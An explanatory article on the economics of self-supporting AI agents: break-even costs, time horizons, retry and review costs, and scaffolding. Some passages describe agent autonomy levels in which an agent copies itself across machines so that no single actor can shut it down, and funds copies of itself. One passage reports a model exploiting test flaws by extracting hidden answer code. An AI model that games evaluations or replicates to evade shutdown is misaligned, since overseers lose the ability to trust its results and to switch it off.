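# How capable an AI agent must be to support itself economically, and how far scaffolding and feedback lower the bar

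## What it means for an AI agent to support itself

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can browse websites, write and run code, send messages and, in some designs, spend money. A person or firm nearly always pays its running costs, which include the model host's fee for each call, server rent and charges for outside services. Economic autonomy is an agent's ability to cover all these costs from its own income, with no human sponsor.

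Researchers and builders disagree about how capable a model must be to support itself. Some think agents must first become reliable on longer tasks. Others think current models would be capable enough with better software around them. A third group thinks the main limits are markets and the identity checks that stop software from opening accounts. Much of the disagreement depends on whether "capable" describes a trained model, a product built on that model, or the product in a particular market, because the three can be rated very differently.

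### Model, scaffold, feedback loop, time horizon

The base model is the trained AI model itself. On its own, it turns text into more text and keeps no memory between calls. The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that provides tools, memory, planning, checks and retries. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) put six agents online with the same scaffold but different base models. The scaffold supplied long-term memory, a timer that activated each agent and a budget counter that charged the agent for every call. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, a small local model. A builder can change either the model or the scaffold and keep the other, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributes.

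A feedback loop is a cycle in which an agent acts, observes the result and changes what it does next. The loop can run within one job, as when a coding agent reads an error message and rewrites a line, or over months, as when an agent gives up a line of work that loses money. The base model doesn't have to change in either case. OpenLife's agents keep their lessons in text files, which the scaffold feeds back to the model each time it starts.

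An agent's time horizon measures how much it can do unaided. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. Many predictions about agents are scaling forecasts, which extrapolate trends in time horizons, benchmark scores or computing power. These forecasts predict when agents will reach a given level of ability, but they don't take prices into account.

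### The break-even condition

The condition for a self-funding agent in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does include prices. *Self-Sovereign Agent* defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts online without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties: operational independence (it works without real-time oversight), resource autonomy (it obtains and spends its own funds without a fixed sponsor), persistence (it can move or copy itself between machines so that no single actor can easily shut it down), and adaptive capability (it changes its strategy or tools when conditions change). Economic autonomy requires only the first two.

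An agent breaks even when its expected revenue over some period, a day or a week for instance, at least equals its operating costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference cost is the price of running the model. Providers usually charge per token, which is a fragment of text, so the agent pays for every page it reads and every plan it drafts, whether or not anyone buys the result. Tool cost covers outside services, such as a paid search interface or a second model that makes images. Cloud cost is the rent for servers and storage, which the agent owes even while it waits for work. In the paper, transaction cost means the fees on cryptocurrency payments, which the agent uses because it has trouble getting a bank account without a legal identity. The retry term covers calls wasted on failed attempts.

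Entering failed model calls under both inference and retries counts them twice. The list of costs also omits the commission, card charges, refunds and perhaps tax that a seller on an ordinary marketplace pays. Nor does it have a separate term for verification cost, the cost of checking whether the work is correct. If the agent hires a second model to check its output, that cost falls under tools or inference. If the client does the checking, the agent bears the cost through a lower price or a refusal to buy.

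Revenue alone therefore doesn't show that an agent can support itself. OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, a Korean news report, relays a developer's claim that an agent no longer needed humans after it won about $5 in prizes in 30 hours. The agent had created some 40 sub-agents, and the report gives no running costs. Qu and colleagues cite a reported operating cost of roughly one dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model. At that rate, running one agent for 30 hours would cost $30. Qu and colleagues also found no comprehensive benchmark that measured revenue and operating cost together.

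The paper describes four levels on the way to full independence. A Level 1 agent is a capable tool whose sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, so revoking its credentials shuts it down. At Level 2 the agent controls funds, buys its own services and meets the break-even condition. It still depends on one host or one identity-checked account, and the provider can switch it off however much money it has. At Level 3 the agent can rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them and resume there, and its lineage persists if new copies start faster than others can take them down. At Level 4 the agent can also modify itself. It observes its results, proposes a change to its strategy or code, tests and deploys it, monitors the effect and rolls it back if things get worse. Economic autonomy requires only Level 2, much less than the paper's title suggests.

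### Agent A and the 75% rule

Suppose an engineer gives a coding agent $50 and sends it to a freelance site to build landing pages for $40 each. Each attempt costs $30 in model calls, so the agent makes $10 if the client accepts the page and loses $30 if not. It needs three accepted pages to recover the loss from one rejection. In general, to avoid losing money, an agent's success rate times the price must at least equal the cost of an attempt. Here, the agent must succeed at least 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, of the time.

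*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same relation as a cost per success. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, the agent needs an average of 1/R attempts for each success, so a success costs C/R. At a 75% success rate, Agent A's cost per success is $40, which is what the client pays. At 60% it is $50, so the agent loses $10 per success even though most of its attempts succeed.

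The required rate moves as soon as anything else does:

| Situation | Pay per accepted job | Cost per attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A as described | $40 | $30 | 75% |
| Better-paying clients | $60 | $30 | 50% |
| Rival sellers push the price down | $32 | $30 | 94% |
| Cheaper model calls | $40 | $10 | 25% |
| Scaffold with more checking | $40 | $36 | 90% |
| Job that takes more calls than it is worth | $40 | $45 | impossible |

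Erol and colleagues observe that scaffolds and heavier inference methods raise the chance of success but typically use more computing. Suppose, as in the scaffold row, that extra checks raise Agent A's success rate from 60% to 80% and add $6 to the cost of each attempt. Its cost per success falls from $50 to $45, but it still loses money at $40 per job. If the checks added only $1 per attempt, the cost per success would be $38.75 and the agent would make a profit.

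Overheads raise the success rate an agent needs to break even. Suppose Agent A pays $60 a month for a server and subscriptions and makes 20 attempts a month, which adds $3 to the cost of each, and the marketplace keeps 10% of the price. The agent now spends $33 on each attempt and earns $36 when it succeeds, so it needs a success rate of about 92%. If it also spends a dollar of model calls on each bid and wins one bid in five, each job costs another $5. The total is then $38, and even an agent that never fails loses money. A better reputation, which wins more bids, or a returning client would help, but getting better at building pages would not be enough.

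For this reason, the capability threshold, the lowest model ability at which an agent breaks even, can be defined only for a particular system in a particular market, not for a model alone. A time horizon is also a limited guide to solvency, because it usually marks the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Agent A needs to succeed on three jobs in four, so it must take shorter jobs than its horizon suggests and accept whatever those jobs pay.

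An agent's success rate can be measured in several ways, and the terms of its work determine which one matters. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and gave each model 20 tries at every task. The top model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 66.5% of single tries and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% all 20 times. The single-try rate matters for an agent that gets one chance per job. If the client will wait while it tries again, and someone can tell a good result from a bad one, the relevant rate is closer to the at-least-once rate. If the contract ends at the first mistake, the all-20 rate matters.

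Those figures also show that failures cluster. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of success on every try at every task, it would succeed on all 20 tries for about 0.03% of tasks. The real figure is 47.5%, which means that it handles many tasks almost without fail and gets others wrong repeatedly. Clustering hurts an agent that retries blindly. If Agent A always gets five of ten jobs right and always fails the other five, the first round costs $300 and yields five finished pages. A second round on the remaining jobs costs $150 and yields none, although the C/R formula, which assumes independent attempts, gives a cost of $60 for each further success. *The Retry Tax* (2026) analyses how the mix of unsolved tasks changes as retries go on, and separates the average cost of all completions from the marginal cost of the next one. An agent that can recognise in advance which jobs it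 does well benefits from clustering, because it can decline the rest and needs to profit only in a narrow line of work.

An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency tied to computing costs, models an agent's treasury as its previous balance plus revenue minus operating cost, and notes that an agent without a paid-up token budget is effectively offline. Runway is the time an agent can operate at a loss before that happens. Agent A's runway is short. With $50 in its wallet, one rejected page leaves it with $20, which is not enough for another attempt.

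The agent's risk of going broke can be calculated if jobs succeed or fail independently, work is always available and there are no other costs. With a success rate of exactly 75%, the agent breaks even on average, but its balance will eventually fall too low to fund another attempt, however large the reserve. At 90%, an agent that starts with $50 gains $6 per attempt on average but still has about an 18% chance of going broke at some point. Starting with $100 cuts that chance to just over 1%. The engineer's choice of starting sum can therefore determine whether an agent survives, even when its model, scaffold and market are all good enough. This also makes one bankrupt agent weak evidence about whether agents of its kind can break even.

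### Hard cases

To be economically autonomous, an agent must earn, hold and spend money itself. An ordinary vending machine can take in more than its stock, electricity and rent cost, but it doesn't support itself, because it neither decides how to earn nor controls what it earns. A person sets its prices, refills it, empties the cash box and pays the bills. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a public blockchain that also falls short. The protocol deducts a charge from the agent's account at every cycle and rejects the cycle if the balance drops below a floor. The agent therefore has running costs of its own, but the deduction is automatic, and its designers leave deliberate spending to a later stage.

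Whether an agent supports itself is less clear when a human opened its accounts. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of a small business run by an AI named Tally. A human set up the accounts, provided a prepaid card with $100 and then left Tally to run the business. If Tally covered its own costs from then on, the help at the start would not disqualify it. It would be at Level 2 and have the weakness Qu and colleagues assign to that level, because whoever holds the legal title can close the account.

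Some agents also receive continuing help from people. By the end of its second day the business had earned nothing and recorded no spending, yet the operator runs in scheduled sessions a few times a day, so someone was evidently paying for the model outside the ledger. The people behind OpenLife created accounts, repaired failures and built changes their agents requested. A strict account would put a price on that labour.

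An agent funded by a grant may run for years without being economically autonomous. OpenLife's agents began with a balance of $600 and were in effect told to last as long as they could. None earned enough to keep going, and after several weeks the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any agent earned on its own was $5, a third of one day's allowance, from a stranger who bought a book of essays.

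*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) records agents' earnings separately from the gifts they receive. In its simulation, an agent loses energy with each model call and each day, gains it from verified work, and gains or loses it through gifts between agents. Of 34 gifts to agents too poor to meet the next daily charge, 32 raised the recipient's balance above that charge. But these gifts don't add to the population's total energy. Across the twelve main simulated worlds, the agents earned 944 units, about a quarter of the roughly 3,840 units in charges calculated from the reported calls and days at the stated prices.

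A subsidy can also lower an agent's costs, where it is harder to see. iLands is a platform whose agents email strangers to ask for paid work, and at least six of them contacted Smith (2026) in two days. According to a statement by its founder, Kaixin Tang, which Smith reposted, each agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 platform credits, called "tokens", and spends about 230 a day on average. Each credit is worth about a tenth of a cent. The starting balance is enough to last two to six weeks without income.

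*I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes buying an article from an iLands agent for $8. If the whole sum reached the agent's balance, it bought about five weeks of average activity. But Tang also wrote that the company was covering a lot of the computing cost. Without knowing how much, we can't tell whether $8 would cover the full cost of five weeks or only a few days, or whether such sales could support the agent.

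The most common case, and the easiest to misread, is a profitable tool whose owner keeps the money. A company may run a support agent that brings in ten times what it costs. The agent is still at Level 1, because the owner receives the revenue and chooses each month whether to pay the bill. Qu and colleagues describe three wallet arrangements that make an agent progressively less dependent on its developer. With a shared wallet, the developer and all copies of the agent draw on one fund, and the developer can cut the copies off by emptying it. In a dual-wallet scheme, each copy keeps what it needs to operate and passes on part of any surplus above a threshold, much like a tax. With independent wallets, the agent keeps everything. An agent under the dual-wallet scheme can be economically autonomous and still make its developer rich, which is one reason Qu and colleagues expect shared and dual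 wallets to appear before independent ones.

### Replication, and an industry without people

Supporting itself and copying itself are separate abilities for an agent, though discussions often conflate them. An agent that covers its costs can run for years as a single instance, and one that earns nothing can still copy itself using a sponsor's account or stolen computing. The two are easy to conflate in the case of the Automaton, which its builder announced in February 2026. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, a Portuguese news report, it pays its costs from its own cryptocurrency wallet, stops when the wallet is empty and may use profit to fund a copy of itself. The report offers no independent confirmation of the builder's claim that the Automaton earns its existence and replicates without a human.

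Replication also costs more than survival. At a 90% success rate Agent A clears $6 per attempt, so it needs eight or nine attempts on average to save the $50 that a copy would start with, and spending that money reduces the time it could survive on its own savings. The copy then bids for the same jobs, so an agent that is profitable alone may not stay profitable as copies multiply. If the extra competition pushes the price from $40 to $32, parent and copy both need a 94% success rate to break even, and at 90% both lose money.

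An AI industry that could run without people is even further removed from one agent's solvency. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence defines three milestones for any sector. A sector reaches adequacy when removing all humans would no longer reduce its output to zero. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the humans, and supremacy when output would rise if the humans left. Farming today has not reached adequacy, because tractors add to the harvest but don't run without people. According to the post, AI research has probably not reached adequacy either, though it may be close. AI production, which includes chips, factories, power plants and everything else AI runs on, is a later and much harder case.

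Agent A needs none of this. It can be solvent while buying its computing from a data centre staffed by human technicians, just as a human freelancer buys electricity. A fully automated industry also doesn't have to contain any agent that supports itself, since every machine in it could belong to a company that pays the costs and keeps the income.

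## The view that agents must first stay reliable over longer tasks

Agent A could support itself with a lower success rate if its jobs paid more. But higher-paying jobs usually take longer, and agents fail more often on longer tasks, which is the starting point of the argument for waiting for better models.

Running a business is also a long task. Even an agent that sells ten-minute jobs has to find clients, remember what it promised them and notice when a line of work stops paying. It has to keep this up for months, with no owner to step in after a bad decision. An agent that becomes unreliable after a few hours can still be useful to an owner, but it can't run the business on its own.

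### What the forecasts extrapolate

Most forecasts about long tasks rest on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an agent succeeds half the time. They timed skilled people on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, all of which a program could score. They ran AI agents on the same tasks and estimated each agent's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate against the human time. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months.

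Progress since then has been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task set. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative.

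METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, down from about four months on the previous version of the chart. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the 2025 figure of seven months.

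These trends can predict when agents will be able to support themselves only if someone also states how long a horizon self-support requires, and few forecasters do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But it and other forecasters try to date milestones other than self-support. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of forecasts that moved earlier in November 2026, discusses systems that could fully automate AI research or do every digital task. An agent that could do every digital task could presumably support itself, if anyone would trade with it. A far less capable agent might break even years earlier, and those forecasts give no date for that.

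### How success falls with task length

An agent that can do an eight-hour task may still fail at a sixteen-hour task, even if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. To explain this, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a skilled human would take. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom.

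If t is the length of the task and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is:

P = 0.5^(t / T50)

Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, where one failure ruins the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. The formula also implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 data, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considers this ratio of one to four close enough to the predicted ratio of about one to three, given the noise.

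Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the risk of failure rise or fall during the task. The formula, called the Weibull distribution, comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. It gives the chance of lasting until time t as exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the overall scale and κ (kappa) sets how the risk changes. Choosing λ so that the chance is one half at T50 turns this into:

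P = 0.5^((t / T50)^κ)

When κ is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. When κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for humans. On a task twice as long as the horizon, the success rate is 25% with κ at 1, 32% with κ at 0.7, and 41% with the human value.

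Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that Hamilton was probably right. A more flexible formula always fits better, but Ord was persuaded because every model's κ came out significantly below 1. Ord also pointed out that, for a given 50% horizon, a lower κ means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 16-hour horizon, which lies between METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 and the working week reported in November.

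| Success rate the agent needs | Longest task if κ = 1 | Longest task if κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 75% (Agent A) | 6.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

An agent whose clients tolerate only one failure in a hundred could take on only very short jobs. The bottom row is also the least certain, because METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it predicts a 99% horizon some 20 times longer than the Weibull formula does. We can't yet tell from the data which is right.

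Hamilton's most useful finding for the view that agents must wait is that κ showed no clear link to model size. Larger models failed less often overall, but their risk of failure didn't fall any faster during a task. If that continues, scaling will lengthen T50 without changing the shape of the curve, and agents will manage month-long plans only once T50 has grown a great deal. Hamilton warns against relying on this finding, because the estimates involve two correlated parameters and little data, especially for weak models that failed almost at once. Ord had been sure that Opus 4.5 would have a κ closer to that of humans, since its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon ordinary, and was puzzled when it didn't.

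### What a finished job costs

*Agent Economics*, a rough calculation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, combined Ord's formula with the cost of retrying. Its author later added Hamilton's curve to the calculation and built *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator that lets users switch between the formula and the curve.

The method extends the cost-per-success calculation used for Agent A. The average number of attempts needed for one success, 1/P, is 2^((t/T50)^κ). The cost of one attempt grows in line with the length of the job, but the number of attempts grows faster, so the cost of a finished job rises more steeply than the price a human would charge for it.

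The revised calculation assumes that a model call costs $0.22 and that the agent makes 80 calls for each hour of human work it replaces. The agent therefore costs $17.60 per hour of human work, compared with $150 for a skilled human, including overheads. The calculation also assumes that the agent's horizon is five hours, about the record at the start of 2026, and that checking the work costs nothing.

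| Length of job | Success rate, κ = 1 | Computing per finished job | Success rate, κ = 0.7 | Computing per finished job | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | $20 | 80% | $22 | $150 |
| 8 hours | 33% | $427 | 38% | $369 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 11% | $2,588 | 21% | $1,346 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | about $180,000 | 5% | $13,744 | $6,000 |

On these assumptions, an agent is far cheaper than a human for a day's work but far too expensive for a week's. The choice of κ affects how expensive the week's work is, but not this conclusion.

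A longer horizon does change the result. With a 16-hour horizon and κ at 0.7, the same 40-hour job is 2.5 times as long as the horizon. Since 2.5^0.7 is about 1.9, the success rate is 0.5^1.9, or about 27%. The agent needs 3.7 attempts on average at $704 each, so the computing costs about $2,600, compared with $6,000 for the human. With a 40-hour horizon, roughly the working week reported in November, the agent needs two attempts on average, which cost about $1,400. The revised calculation uses $0.50 a call at that horizon, on the assumption that more capable models cost more to run. Even at that price, the computing would cost only $3,200.

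So if METR's estimates are close, the week-long job went from far too expensive to profitable within a year, counting only computing costs. The result depends little on κ, since the computing bill at a 16-hour horizon stays between about $2,300 and $3,400 across Hamilton's range for AI models. What buyers will pay matters more. To cover a bill of $2,600, the agent must earn about $66 for each hour of human work it replaces. That is less than half of what the calculation assumes a skilled employee costs, but the agent would lose money on every job for a client who can hire someone for $30 an hour.

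### Cheaper tokens or longer horizons

*Agent Economics* concludes that lower costs can do little to move the point at which agents stop being worthwhile. The cost of a job is proportional to the price of a model call, but it depends exponentially on the agent's horizon. With a five-hour horizon, halving the price of calls cuts the cost of the 40-hour job from $13,700 to $6,900, which is still more than the human charges. Doubling the horizon instead cuts it to $4,400.

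That advantage shrinks as the horizon approaches the length of the job. At a horizon of 16 hours, halving the price cuts the bill to about $1,300, while doubling the horizon cuts it only to $1,600. With κ at 0.7, doubling the horizon saves more than halving the price only for jobs more than about four times as long as the current horizon. The conclusion in *Agent Economics* was right for week-long jobs at the start of 2026, but by the end of the year, on METR's estimates, it held only for jobs of a month or so.

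Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of finished work because models differ in how many tokens they use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 at a price per token 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI claims that the new model scored higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the old model's cost. If so, most of the saving came from using fewer tokens. On another of OpenAI's tests, the new model generated 22% fewer output tokens. Combined with the price cut, that would reduce the cost of output by about 38%.

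These are a seller's figures for its own product on benchmark tasks. The revised *Agent Economics* calculation instead assumes that the price of a call more than doubles between early 2026 and late 2027, because more capable models do more reasoning at each step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. But researchers may have given their agents more to do, so the increase doesn't show whether a finished job became cheaper or more expensive.

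### The cost of checking

An agent can retry a failed job only if someone notices that it failed. The revised calculation includes the cost of a person reviewing each attempt, assumed to take 20% of the job's length at the same $150 an hour. For the 40-hour job, review takes eight hours and costs $1,200 per attempt, well above the $704 for computing.

The cost of review reverses the result at a 16-hour horizon. With 3.7 attempts at $1,904 each, a finished job costs about $7,100, and the human is cheaper again. The agent needs a horizon of about 19.5 hours to match the human's $6,000. Even if computing were free, it would still need 12 hours, because the reviewer has to read every failed attempt. Review also makes reliability matter more than price again. At 16 hours, halving the price of calls lowers the total to $5,800, while doubling the horizon lowers it to $4,300, because an agent that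 fails less often also needs less reviewing.

The 20% is a guess, and the true share varies widely with the kind of work. A test suite can check code at almost no cost, and splitting a long job into parts with a check after each can reduce the cost further. But there is no cheap way to check a market analysis or a choice of product. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent running its own business must make many decisions that are hard to check, such as what to sell and when to give up on a client, and it may not learn for weeks that it chose badly.

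### A date for self-support

The revised calculation is unusual in giving a date for self-support. By this calculation, a pair of AI systems, one doing the work and the other checking it, could plausibly start its own business from late 2027.

The date depends on the horizon reaching 40 hours. The author started from five hours in February 2026 and assumed a doubling every seven months, which gives 40 hours in November 2027. At that point the worker gets half of its 40-hour jobs right. The checker would catch 90% of errors if its mistakes were independent of the worker's, but the author assumes that the two miss many of the same errors, so the checker catches only 45%. Out of 100 jobs, 50 are good, the checker stops 22 or 23 of the bad ones, and the remaining 27 or 28 go to clients. About 64% of the jobs clients receive are good. The author estimates that an established worker and checker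 would earn $2 million to $3 million a year at $6,000 a job.

Getting established is the hard part, and the author treats it as a single plan that would take a human 160 hours. The plan includes creating a credible presence, arranging payment and finding the first clients. An agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds 16% of the time, and ten independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

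Some of these assumptions are generous. Clients keep paying a skilled human's price even though more than a third of deliveries are bad, and the author says the figures for how quickly clients leave have no empirical basis. Ten attempts at starting a business aren't independent if the agent makes the same mistake each time. Someone also has to pay for the attempts. At $0.22 a call, a 160-hour attempt costs about $2,800, so ten failures would cost about $28,000 before the first sale, or $64,000 at the $0.50 a call that the author expects by then.

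The seven-month doubling time errs in the other direction. If METR's November estimate is right, the horizon reached about 40 hours one year earlier than the author forecast. By the same calculation, a pair of agents trying to set up in business at the end of 2026 would have roughly a one-in-six chance of success per attempt. People can therefore test the forecast now. If well-funded attempts keep failing far more often than that, either the horizon overstates what agents can do in business or something other than reliability is stopping them.

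### How well the horizon measures earning power

There are good reasons to think the horizon does overstate it. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has only an estimate of how long a person would take. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a central estimate of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With κ at 0.7, the computing for a finished 40-hour job costs about $12,200 at the bottom of that interval and $1,150 at the top, so the same measurement is consistent with an agent going broke or making a comfortable profit. METR's November task set includes more long tasks, which should help, though METR still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

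Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A client has no use for work of that kind, so an agent's horizon for paid jobs may be shorter than an estimate that counts such attempts as successes.

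The time a task takes humans isn't an even scale of its difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Progress may be uneven even when the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

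The estimates of κ have a weakness that affects the expected cost of retries. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure appear to fall over time even if it is constant within each task. Agents tend to fail earlier on hard tasks, so the runs that last longest are mostly on easy ones. A mixture of people with different abilities could produce the low human κ in the same way. Suppose that an agent succeeds at half of its 40-hour jobs 50% of the time and at the other half 4% of the time. Its average success rate is 27%, the same as in the earlier example. But the easy jobs take an average of two attempts and the hard ones take 25, so an equal mix averages 13.5 attempts per job and costs about $9,500 per job instead of $2,600. As with Agent A, it helps to recognise the easy jobs, which cost only $1,400 each.

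METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, and running a business involves many other kinds of work. Even within software, ordinary work seems harder for agents than METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates put the 50% horizon at roughly three hours, a small fraction of a working week. With a three-hour horizon, the computing for a finished 40-hour job would cost about $49,000.

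Naam makes a similar comparison at the 80% level in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the agents' horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that a specialist might need as little as a tenth as long. Researchers also give their agents vague or impossible tasks, and Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure to account for this. Freelance clients write vague briefs too, so the company figures may better reflect the work a self-supporting agent would face, although the agent could turn down the worst requests.

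OpenAI's figures also suggest that task length matters less than the formulas imply. If doubling the length squared the success rate, a rate of 46% would fall to 21%. With κ at 0.7, it would fall to 28%, but OpenAI reports 35%. The kind of work makes a bigger difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An agent trying to support itself might gain more from choosing suitable work than from staying reliable over longer tasks.

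An agent might also do best with short jobs. Even with a three-hour horizon and κ at 0.7, an agent finishes a one-hour job about 72% of the time, at a computing cost of $24, compared with $150 for a human. By this estimate, agents were already cheap enough for short jobs in early 2026. The case for waiting therefore rests mainly on the claim that running a business is itself a long task.

Most failures in business aren't final. A shop can botch a job, refund the client and open again the next day, as long as it has money left. If any failure were final, a year in business would be like a single task worth 2,000 hours of human work, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon and κ at 0.7 would have about one chance in 45,000 of completing it. A few mistakes do end a business, such as losing the key to its wallet, getting banned from its only marketplace or agreeing to a contract it can't afford to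 break. An agent's survival depends more on how often it makes these mistakes than on how often it fails a job, but a time horizon counts both as failures.

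## The view that today's models suffice with better systems around them

A better scaffold can prevent some fatal mistakes even if the model stays the same. A spending cap can keep an agent from signing a contract it can't afford, and a backup can keep it from losing the key to its wallet. Some researchers and builders extend this reasoning to the whole business and think that current models, or slightly better ones, could support themselves with the right system around them.

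*The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this view. Its author thinks today's models might already be "smart enough". In the essay, Agent A earns a small profit from landing pages, writes down what it has learned and pays for a copy of itself that starts with those notes. Later copies try different strategies, and the ones that make money pay for more copies. The agents become more capable through better tools and strategies, without new training runs. The author calls the scenarios illustrative, not predictive. One reader replied that the idea wasn't new.

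### Unhobbling

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) explored an earlier form of this idea, about models in general rather than self-supporting agents. They reviewed five types of methods for improving a model after its initial training: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating data. They compared the methods by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. According to Epoch AI's summary, some of these methods give the same improvement as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost.

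Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such gains "unhobbling" in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models have abilities they can't use because of the way people run them. A person who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and so did models until people prompted them to work step by step. Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 was clever enough to do a good part of many people's jobs, but compared it to a new hire five minutes after arriving. The model needed to learn about the job, think for longer and use a computer as people do. He wrote that this would probably take somewhat better base models than GPT-4, but "possibly not even that much better".

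But unhobbling covers much more than scaffolding. Aschenbrenner includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He cites a finding that raters liked a small model trained this way as much as one over 100 times larger without this training. He also cites METR's tests of GPT-4 on agent tasks, where the base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later versions with better training, tools and scaffolding scored nearly 40%. Training therefore produced the first 15 points of improvement and some of the rest. An agent that buys model calls from OpenAI or Anthropic can rewrite its own prompts and tools, but it can't retrain the model this way.

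Longer thinking also costs money, which matters more to a self-supporting agent than to a company. Aschenbrenner cites a 2021 result that, in the board game Hex, about 16 times more computing during play could replace 10 times more computing during training. A developer pays for training once, but an agent pays for thinking on every job. If Agent A used 16 times as many tokens, its $30 attempt at a $40 landing page would cost $480.

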